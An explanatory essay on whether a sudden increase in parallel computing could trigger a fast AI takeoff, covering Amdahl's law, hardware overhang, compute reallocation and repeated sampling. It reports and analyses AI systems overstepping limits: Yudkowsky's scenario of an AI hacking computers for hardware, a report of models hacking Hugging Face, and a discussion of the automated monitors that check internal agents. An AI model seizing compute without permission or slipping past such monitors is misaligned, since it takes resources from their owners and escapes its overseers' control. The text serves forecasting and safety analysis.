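# Could a Sudden Increase in Parallel Computing Cause a Fast AI Takeoff?

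## The scenario and the argument for it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers think this period could be very short, and one possible cause they describe is a sudden increase in hardware. For example, the owner of an AI system that runs on 1,000 processors might move it overnight to 1,000,000. The program would be unchanged, but it would have a thousand times as much computing power available. If the extra hardware made the system far more capable, much of what its developers had learned by testing it at the smaller size would be out of date, and they might have little time to test it again.

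### Fast and slow, continuous and discontinuous

A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which leaves governments, rival companies and the public little time to respond. A slow one takes years or decades. Writers define these terms differently. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Katja Grace lists these definitions in *Superintelligence 6*, her summary of one chapter for a reading group. A two-month takeoff would therefore be moderate in Bostrom's terms, though outsiders would still struggle to react to it.

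Whether a takeoff is continuous depends on how it compares with the earlier trend, not on how long it takes. A discontinuity is a single step that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as an example of continuity, because each was clearly better than the one before and none was a complete surprise given its larger scale and better training. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual version in which early AI tools speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of the research themselves, so progress accelerates gradually. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* forecasts a transition that is smooth but still very fast. The overnight move to a million processors is a candidate for a discontinuity because the whole increase arrives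 at once.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* cites figures from the research organisation Epoch showing that the compute used to build the most powerful models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about five years (4 to the fifth power is 1,024), so the overnight increase would be equivalent to roughly five years of ordinary growth.

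The comparison also depends on progress in algorithms. Halving the calculation a program needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so researchers multiply raw compute by such gains to get effective compute. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year on top of the fourfold growth in raw compute, effective compute would rise eightfold a year, and a thousandfold jump in processors would equal a little over three years of growth.

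Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Inference is running the finished model, and each running copy is an instance. Training a powerful model takes far more compute than running one instance of it, so a company that has just finished a training run has enough processors to run many instances at once. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, written before GPT-5, estimates that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on hundreds of thousands of tasks at once, rising to millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls the gap between training and inference compute the training/inference asymmetry, and gives a simple reason why it can grow. To train on ten times as much data in the same number of weeks, a developer needs a computer ten times as large, which can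 then run ten times as many instances.

The owner of a million processors can therefore run many more instances of the model they already have, let it make many more attempts at one problem, or train a new and larger model. If the instances are good enough at AI research, the owner can also set them to work on better AI. Running more instances takes effect the same night, while a large training run takes weeks or months. That is still quick enough for a fast takeoff, but it gives the developers time that running more instances does not.

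### Serial speed and parallelism

A million processors can do many calculations at the same time, which is called parallelism. Some work cannot be done in parallel because each step needs the result of the step before. A single processor that ran a million times faster would speed up that work too. The serial depth of the work is the number of steps that must be done one after another, however many processors are available.

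In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats time, as an economic resource, as serial depth, meaning the number of steps that can be done one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. In his example, the chip maker Intel has not doubled its research staff to release new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that its later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Even an ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 10^14 steps in sequence in a day, while a human neuron, firing about a hundred times a second, manages fewer than ten million.

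The serial speed of processors has stopped rising, or nearly so. Until about 2004, chip makers improved performance mainly by running each processor at a higher frequency. Higher frequencies use more power and produce more heat, and when the heat became unmanageable, manufacturers began putting more cores on each chip instead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that growth in serial speed had almost completely broken down. A sudden gain in hardware is therefore almost always a gain in parallelism.

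How much faster a job gets depends on how much of it can run in parallel. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and the formula that bears his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

where N is the number of processors, f is the share of the job that they can divide among themselves, and S is the speed-up over a single processor. The formula is bookkeeping. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 95 of those hours can go to any number of processors at once (f = 0.95). On 1,000 processors the 95 hours shrink to about six minutes, but the other five hours remain, so the job takes 5.095 hours and the speed-up is about 19.6. No number of processors can push it past 20, because the five serial hours never shrink. For this job, the overnight move from 1,000 processors to 1,000,000 saves less than six minutes.

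The result changes a great deal as the serial share falls:

| Share of the job that can run in parallel | Speed-up on 1,000 processors | Speed-up on 1,000,000 processors | Gain from the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.6 | 20.0 | 1.02 times |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 | 2 times |
| 99.99% | 909 | 9,901 | 11 times |
| 99.9999% | 999 | 500,000 | 500 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |

Even these figures overstate the larger machine's advantage, because the formula leaves out the time that processors spend exchanging data and waiting for it. Past a certain point, adding processors can increase this overhead enough to make a job slower.

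Amdahl's law, however, assumes that the size of the job is fixed, and John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to take on bigger jobs. If f is instead the share of the large machine's own running time that it spends on parallel work, the speed-up is (1 − f) + fN. With f at 0.95, that gives about 950 on 1,000 processors and about 950,000 on 1,000,000, so a thousandfold increase in processors yields nearly a thousandfold increase in speed-up. The two formulas are compatible because Amdahl's measures how much sooner a given job ends, while Gustafson's measures how much more work fits into a given time. Finding one long proof, in which each step depends on the last, is closer to Amdahl's case, while answering a thousand times as many separate questions is closer to Gustafson's. Much of the disagreement about the overnight scenario is about which case more closely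 resembles the work that would make an AI dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2008

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 post, "Hard Takeoff" (his term for a fast takeoff), that a sudden gain in hardware could set off a takeoff. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues have collected the essays in a book. Yudkowsky also considers other possible causes in the post, including an AI that rewrites its own program, a hidden threshold in general intelligence, and a new insight.

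The passage on hardware begins with an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It then studies the machine code of operating systems and routers, finds weaknesses, and takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought this would require patience with a great deal of low-level code rather than genius, and he added that there might be legal ways to get the same result, such as renting a bigger cloud. By assumption, the AI is no more efficient than before, but it can now run the same program on several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more hardware.

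How much an AI gains from extra hardware depends on its program. Yudkowsky allowed that a crude program might make only a modest, linear gain from several orders of magnitude more computing power. His example was chess, where a search program needs exponentially more time to climb the same number of ranks that a human player gains by steady study. He suggested that an AI somewhere between brute search and human understanding might improve itself ten times as fast with 10,000 times the computing power. He based this guess on no measurements, but if the relation is a power law, the speed of self-improvement grows as the fourth root of computing power. The thousandfold jump in the overnight case would then make self-improvement about 5.6 times as fast.

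A factor of 5.6 is a long way from superintelligence, so the rest of the argument depends on what the AI does with it. Yudkowsky was interested in the kind of feedback described in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. This loop, in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating, is called an intelligence explosion. The 2008 post uses bonds to illustrate the difference feedback makes. An investor who puts in the same sum every year and spends the interest gains linearly, y = mt, while one who reinvests the interest in more bonds gains according to dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt).

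Extra hardware strengthens such a loop in two ways. It gives the AI more computing power to search for improvements, and it makes each improvement more valuable because the improvement applies to a larger machine. Yudkowsky's 2013 report illustrates the second point with a million-dollar innovation that makes every process in a company 1 per cent better. This would be a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but a very good one for a company worth a billion.

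He compares the result to a pile of uranium. The pile's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Adding uranium bricks raises k, even though each brick is like the last, because a neutron then meets more uranium before it escapes. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are delayed, coming from the slower decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Fermi knew all this beforehand and drew out the control rod in measured steps. An experimenter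 who just kept adding bricks to see what happened would not have had that safety margin.

Yudkowsky says he does not offer the pile as an argument by analogy. It illustrates a threshold, but whether AI has one is in dispute. The closest his writing comes to the overnight scenario is a footnote in his 2013 report. In it, an incautious group with plenty of hardware gets excited about an AI's early results and tries running it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The AI is already capable of significant self-improvement, and the added hardware raises k from below 1 to above 1. Yudkowsky says he sees very little way to put a number on the probability of this. Although he is its best-known advocate, he does not treat the scenario as the main route to a fast takeoff, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than added hardware in general.

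Amdahl's law seems to be a serious obstacle here, since all of the stolen or rented hardware is parallel. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that returns on processing power need not fall off logarithmically on the way to human intelligence, even when the increase is "strictly parallel rather than serial". His evidence was the growth of the brain in human evolution, and his argument requires whoever writes the software to be at least as good at exploiting the new hardware as natural selection was. He also warned that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, although a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Adding more minds is different from enlarging one, and it is a much easier way to use a million processors acquired overnight.

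### Hardware overhang

Yudkowsky's AI finds its new hardware on other people's desks. Bostrom's contribution was to ask why so much of it might be lying ready. *Superintelligence* treats the pace of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks hardware could be one of the easier parts to improve, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

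The opportunity is greatest if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more hardware already exists than a newly found AI program needs to run. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes how one could arise, which it calls a computing overhang. In this scenario, chips keep getting cheaper, but the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When somebody finds them, a vast stock of cheap computing power is available to run them. The AI can be copied across that stock, and AIs soon outnumber humans. If the first such program ran on $100 million worth of hardware, and a government could obtain $100 billion worth, the overhang would be a thousandfold, the same as in the overnight case.

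AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a scenario in which the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while. The order matters for policy as well as forecasting. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading guide, reports Bostrom's view that the more hardware has progressed by the time machine intelligence arrives, the larger the overhang will be, and so the faster the intelligence explosion.

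Software has freed up hardware on this scale before. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But those gains accumulated over fifteen years, and people used them as they came. An overhang produces a sudden takeoff only if most of the improvement in software arrives at once.

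### The five premises

Yudkowsky and Bostrom supply the parts of an argument that neither of them states in quite this form. Laid out in order, it has five premises:

1. The hardware applied to one AI system can grow by orders of magnitude in a short time.
2. The system turns the extra hardware into a large gain in capability.
3. No slightly weaker system has already taken most of that gain.
4. The developers do not break the jump into tested steps, or their tests miss the danger.
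5. The developers' care does not prevent the catastrophe.

A fast takeoff by this route requires the first three premises. To see why the third is needed, suppose a company moves its AI from 1,000 processors to 1,000,000 when a rival has already been running a similar system on 500,000 for some time. The company's system improves suddenly, so premises 1 and 2 hold, but the effect on the world is small because nearly the same capability already existed. Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension, because the easier it is to get a million processors, the more likely it is that somebody has already used them on a weaker system.

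Premise 2 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the added processors alone take the system from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the weak version, they take it only past the threshold at which it can keep improving itself, and the intelligence explosion produces the remaining gains. The weak version requires much less added hardware, and a five- or sixfold increase might be enough if the system was already close to the threshold. But it also assumes that such a threshold exists and that progress beyond it is rapid.

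Premises 4 and 5 are needed for the separate claim that a fast takeoff would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky writes that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Premise 4 is about the step size, the factor by which compute grows between one round of tests and the next. A developer who goes from 1,000 processors to 1,000,000 with a step size of ten gets two chances to stop, at 10,000 and 100,000, while one who makes the jump overnight gets none. If an AI takes the hardware for itself, as in the 2008 post, the developers have no choice. Premise 5 is about what could still prevent a catastrophe if testing failed or never took place. The developers might have given the system safe goals, confined it, or kept the means to shut it down.

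The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Someone who gave every premise a probability of 70 per cent would put a fast takeoff by this route at about 34 per cent and a catastrophe at about 17 per cent.

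## How the hardware applied to one AI could jump

Premise 1 says that the hardware applied to one AI system can grow by orders of magnitude in a short time. How many instances of a model its owner can run depends on three quantities. If the owner's machines perform H useful calculations per second, a share s of them works on the model, and each instance needs c calculations per second, the number of instances is

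n = sH / c

The owner can raise the share s by taking machines from other work, raise H by getting more machines, or lower c by finding a more efficient program. The share can change in a day, while a new data centre usually takes a year or more to build.

### Turning a training cluster over to running copies

The quickest large change comes at the end of a training run, when the cluster (a large group of processors wired together to work as one machine) is free to run the model it trained. Until then, only a few copies exist for testing.

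Tom Davidson, a researcher on takeoff speeds, worked out the number of copies for GPT-4 in a footnote on the blog Planned Obsolescence. GPT-4 is now a historical example, since OpenAI released it in March 2023, but the method still works. Davidson starts from an estimate that training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and assumes that it lasted four months, or about 10^7 seconds. The cluster therefore performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run of calculation through the whole model. Davidson puts a forward pass of GPT-4 at about 10^12 FLOP, which gives

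3 × 10^18 / 10^12 = 3 × 10^6 passes per second

That is enough to write one token per second on 3 million tasks, or ten tokens per second on 300,000.

The figure of 10^12 comes from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a model uses its training compute best when it learns from about 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to 3 × 10^25 gives 500 billion parameters. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or about 10^12 FLOP in total.

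The number of copies a cluster can run of a model it has trained depends on the amount of training data and the length of the training run, not on the size of the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP and a forward pass takes 2N, so a cluster that trained the model in T seconds can then run 3D/T passes per second. Davidson's forecasts for GPT-5 and GPT-6 also assumed ten times the parameters each time, but this did not affect the tenfold rise in copies. A developer who trains a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make it cheaper to run, can run even more copies.

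The cluster would not have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's parameters, as Davidson points out, but one set can serve many tasks at once. A "copy" here means a separate stream of work.

Companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), so an updated calculation has to start from the hardware. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, according to Epoch AI, which assumes in a worked example that training gets 30 per cent of that. xAI built a cluster, Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, which on these assumptions performs 3 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. A reasonable example for 2026 is a cluster that draws one gigawatt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which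 Epoch converts into roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents (other chips counted by their speed relative to an H100), according to ClawdBytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026). At that ratio, one gigawatt would supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

| Cluster | Useful FLOP per second | Copies of a GPT-4-sized model | Copies of the largest model it could train in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
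| The one that trained GPT-4 | 3 × 10^18 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million | 950,000 |
| One gigawatt | 2.7 × 10^20 | 27 million | 2.8 million |

Every copy in the table writes ten tokens per second. The last column follows the Chinchilla rule, under which a cluster ten times as fast trains a model about three times as large and can run about three times as many copies of it. The table probably overstates the number of copies. Chips often write text less efficiently than they train, because they spend time fetching parameters from memory, and an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task on its own with tools) also has to read a great deal. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines the H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed, which suits training best, but treats it as a strong proxy for inference too.

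If testers had been running a thousand copies of the new model, a one-gigawatt cluster could run nearly three million. The chips, power supply and network are already in place, so the company would only need to load different software, which should take hours or days. Few people outside the company could notice the change, because the data centre was already drawing its power.

The company could go further by stopping its other research and using those machines to run copies too. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, describe the final training run as the last step in a long process of running experiments, generating artificial data and training models that are never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That share covers the whole year, so if those runs occupied four months,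 they used about 30 per cent of the research machines while they lasted, and the whole research fleet was about three times the size of the training cluster. Using the whole fleet to run copies would therefore make the jump about three times as large.

### Moving compute between uses inside a company

A company can also move machines from one kind of work to another while training continues. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models, reported that the share of research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute runs models that write and test code for OpenAI's own staff.

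The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference could grow 100-fold with little change in the total. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If it rose from 0.05 to 5 per cent, 95 per cent of research compute was still used for other things at the end. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the 100-fold figure, say they do not know how much AI companies spend on this kind of inference, but they think its share of research spending is probably still low compared with staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in six months. If OpenAI's research compute grew at that rate, the amount used for internal coding inference rose about 180-fold while the total less than doubled. The 180-fold rise is the relevant figure for how much hardware one AI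 system can get, but the company cannot repeat such a gain for long, because a share of 5 per cent can grow at most another 20-fold.

The same announcement reports a much smaller rise in output, with internal use of agents, measured in tokens, growing about 22-fold over the same six months. The two figures may cover different activities, since the token figure seems to include teams such as sales and finance. If they did cover the same work, compute per token would have risen about eightfold, perhaps because staff had switched to larger models. Either way, the 100-fold figure is weak evidence of how many more instances OpenAI was running.

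The 100-fold rise took six months, which is a doubling about every four weeks. But OpenAI's staff were adopting a new tool as it became useful to them, and the hardware would not have prevented management from ordering the same change in a day. Customers can make a smaller change of the same kind with GPT-5.6's ultra setting, which by default runs four agents in parallel on one task. OpenAI has also tested configurations with 16 agents.

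Anthropic says that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each agent ran the larger model in the table's last column at ten tokens per second, together they would need about 10,000 H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of a one-gigawatt cluster. This estimate is rough, because an agent uses almost no compute while it waits for a program to finish and considerably more while it reads. If it is about right, a company with a one-gigawatt cluster could run a hundred times as many of these agents without buying more chips.

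Anthropic's staff would notice such a jump, if only because of the extra monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions, about one every 80 seconds for each agent, and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. With a hundred times as many agents, people would have about 5,000 cases a week to read if the rates stayed the same.

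Outsiders would find it much harder to tell. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public knowledge of automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, which would rise if a company replaced staff with processors.

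Customers might notice if a company took the machines from its public service. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies probably have few idle machines. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers already see tighter rate limits, the caps on how much each customer may use, as a sign of shortage. A company that took half its public capacity for internal use would have to tighten those limits and lose revenue. If it took machines from its own experiments instead, it would lose research progress, but customers would see no difference.

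### A more efficient algorithm

If someone finds a way to run the same model with a tenth of the computation, the owner can run ten times as many instances on existing machines. Installing the new program takes days at most and requires no purchase or construction that outsiders could see. This is the hardware overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described.

Software efficiency has improved quickly but, on average, not suddenly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two imperfect estimates. Epoch found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), but its analysis left out improvements made after the main training. Another analysis found that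 the number of tokens per dollar doubled every 3.6 months, but that also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. If efficiency doubles every six months, it grows by 12 per cent in a month, tenfold in 20 months and a thousandfold in about five years.

A jump would need one discovery worth several years of this progress. The best evidence for such discoveries comes from techniques applied after training, such as better prompts or letting a model use tools. Forethought reports that in particular domains, a single technique of this kind is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. These techniques improve what a model can do on certain tasks, but they do not let the owner run a hundred times as many instances of it.

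The techniques that do cut running costs tend to bring smaller gains. OpenAI lists several that it used for GPT-5.6, including caching (keeping results for reuse), better kernels (the low-level routines that run on each chip) and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. GPT-5.6 did some of this work itself. OpenAI says that any one of these improvements may look limited but that they compound. Some also have a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel already reaches half of a chip's possible speed, so further work can at most double its speed.

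OpenAI says that Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional tasks at about one-sixteenth of the estimated cost. An owner who switched from Fable 5 to Luna could run about sixteen times as much of this work for the same money. But prices include profit margins, so they don't directly measure how much computing each model uses. Luna is also not a general substitute for Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, OpenAI reports scores of 62.7 per cent for Luna and 80 per cent for Fable 5. Sudden tenfold gains on some tasks therefore look realistic, but a sudden thousandfold gain on all tasks would need a kind of discovery that language models have not yet produced.

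### Pooling clusters

A merger or a government order could let one AI use several companies' machines. The world's supply of AI chips limits the size of the jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as ClawdBytes reports from the same analysis. Acquiring every AI chip on Earth would therefore have increased its compute only seven- to tenfold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, and a merger of all three would have given OpenAI less than 2.4 times what it already had.

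Pooling hardware makes a bigger difference for a small company. If a company with 20,000 H100-equivalents handed its model to OpenAI, the model could run on 85 times as much hardware.

Once somebody had the authority to use the machines, putting them to work might not take long. Separate copies of a model need little communication with one another, so they can run in different data centres and on different kinds of chips. Training one model across many sites is much harder. Getting the authority takes longer, since large mergers require months of negotiation and regulatory review. A government in an emergency might act faster, and it would not have to deal with many firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, primarily Microsoft, Oracle and a few others. An order to those companies would cover machines used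 by several AI developers at once.

Some developers belong to larger companies that could similarly give them more hardware without a merger. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically get their compute from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google rents some of its compute to Anthropic, and in principle it could let such a contract lapse and give the machines to DeepMind. None of this could stay secret for long, because every customer who lost capacity would know.

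### Machines taken without permission

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI got its extra hardware by breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's models have since hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some training after finding out, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

However, an AI that breaks into a computer may still be unable to run a large model on it. Ordinary computers are numerous, but most have too little memory for such a model, and the connections between them are slow. The chips suited to the work are in data centres with paying customers waiting to use them, so missing capacity costs the owners money and gives them a reason to investigate. It is therefore very hard to estimate how large a jump an AI could make this way, though a thousandfold increase for a model that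 already runs on a large cluster would exceed the world's supply of AI chips. A much smaller gain could still matter if the AI were just short of the threshold for self-improvement. A jump made with hacked computers is also the only kind that the AI's developers might be the last to discover.

### Buying and building

A small user can get more hardware almost at once by renting it. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months. Google Cloud, for example, requires between six hours and three days' notice, according to Epoch AI. Somebody who has developed a program on one chip can therefore move it to a thousand within days, for less than $30 million. This is a small version of the overnight scenario, but the program would still be running on less than a thousandth of the hardware that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

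Beyond that scale, the lead time (the time from planning a project to using the result) grows with the amount of money involved. Epoch's estimates are:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
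| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, though its analysis uses eight months in one passage. xAI completed Colossus faster than this pattern suggests, in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a longer lead time of four to five years.

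Cost also limits how fast the hardware could grow. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion worth of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times as large would cost about $10 trillion at the same prices. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch expects investors to fund increases of about tenfold at a time and to look at the returns before funding the next one.

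Measured growth in AI hardware and spending has been far too slow for a jump within weeks. GPT-4's cluster had 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and Colossus, about two years later, was roughly ten times as fast on the assumptions used above. OpenAI's spending on compute rose 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes almost three years. It takes just under two years at 3.3-fold a year, the rate for the world's AI chips, and 20 months at fourfold, the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending is growing according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch predicted in its analysis of lead times that growth would soon slow, delaying a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The figures for Anthropic and for AI chips as a whole do not show such a slowdown yet.

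A developer with a very valuable AI could also outbid other buyers for new chips. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, note that AI chips took up only about 15 per cent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Converting the rest from phone chips and other products would multiply the output of AI chips by six or seven. Those chips would still arrive over months and add to a large existing stock. Raising production by more than tenfold over the trend would require new factories. Greenblatt and Mallen expect that building them would be slow and would show the world how powerful the AI had become. They still think there is about a 60 per cent chance that a developer reaches an AI capable of taking over without any such expansion.

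### Which jumps fit into a few weeks

At the measured rates, the stock of chips grows by about 10 per cent in a month and software efficiency by 12 per cent, which together multiply effective computing by about 1.24. Without a merger or an exceptional discovery, almost all of a larger jump has to come from the owner devoting a larger share of its machines to the AI. Since that share cannot exceed 100 per cent, the largest possible jump is about 1.24 divided by the starting share. A tenfold jump within a month therefore requires the AI to start with at most 12 per cent of its owner's machines, a hundredfold jump at most 1.2 per cent, and a thousandfold jump at most 0.12 per cent.

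A company's main product may already run on half of its machines, in which case reallocating the rest could at most double the product's hardware. The internal agents of a large developer could probably grow tenfold and perhaps a hundredfold. A model that has just finished training could grow a thousandfold or more, because it starts from a handful of test copies. So could a system that had been given few machines because nobody thought it deserved more, or one whose owner had just ended a pause in its use. Gains from different sources also multiply. An AI with 1 per cent of its owner's hardware could gain a factor of 100 from reallocation, a factor of two from a merger and a factor of five from a better algorithm, for a total factor of 1,000, though all three are unlikely to happen in the same month.

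Premise 1 is therefore credible for tenfold and hundredfold jumps, and for thousandfold jumps from a very small base. In each case the added hardware would run more copies of the AI, because the company would have to train a larger model before it could run one. The few companies that already have a million processors could move an AI from 1,000 to 1,000,000 overnight, if they had some reason to keep it on 1,000 until then.

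## Gains from running more copies or attempts at once

Premise 2 is that the system turns extra hardware into a large gain in capability. The simplest way to use a thousand times as many processors with a finished model is to run a thousand times as many separate jobs. The owner gets far more work done, but a job that was too hard for one copy is still too hard for every copy.

To solve a harder problem, the owner has to put many copies to work on it. They can make separate attempts, vote on the answer, search a tree of possible steps, or divide the problem among themselves. The gain depends mostly on whether right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones, and on how much of the work has to happen in order.

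### Repeated attempts

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can give a different answer every time it tries a problem. If each attempt has the same probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent, the model fails on nearly every attempt, but the probability of at least one right answer is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and more than 99.9 per cent for 1,000. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts raise that probability only to 0.1 per cent. If p is zero, it stays at zero however many attempts the model makes.

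Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on five sets of problems in mathematics and programming. On four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each problem. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. The researchers stopped at 250 attempts per issue on this set because each attempt involves a long exchange between the model and its tools. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which they call coverage, rose steadily on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent in a single attempt.

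The scores are out of date, but the way they rise with the number of attempts is still informative. With the Llama models, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, the average gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase would then add about three times as much as a tenfold one, whether the owner starts from one attempt or a hundred, until coverage nears 100 per cent.

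Some weak models gained a lot from repeated attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. But eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Pythia's chance of solving a problem on each attempt may not be zero, since a chance as high as 0.03 per cent could still produce 10,000 failures by bad luck. Even so, 10,000 times as much hardware would not have helped these models solve any of the problems.

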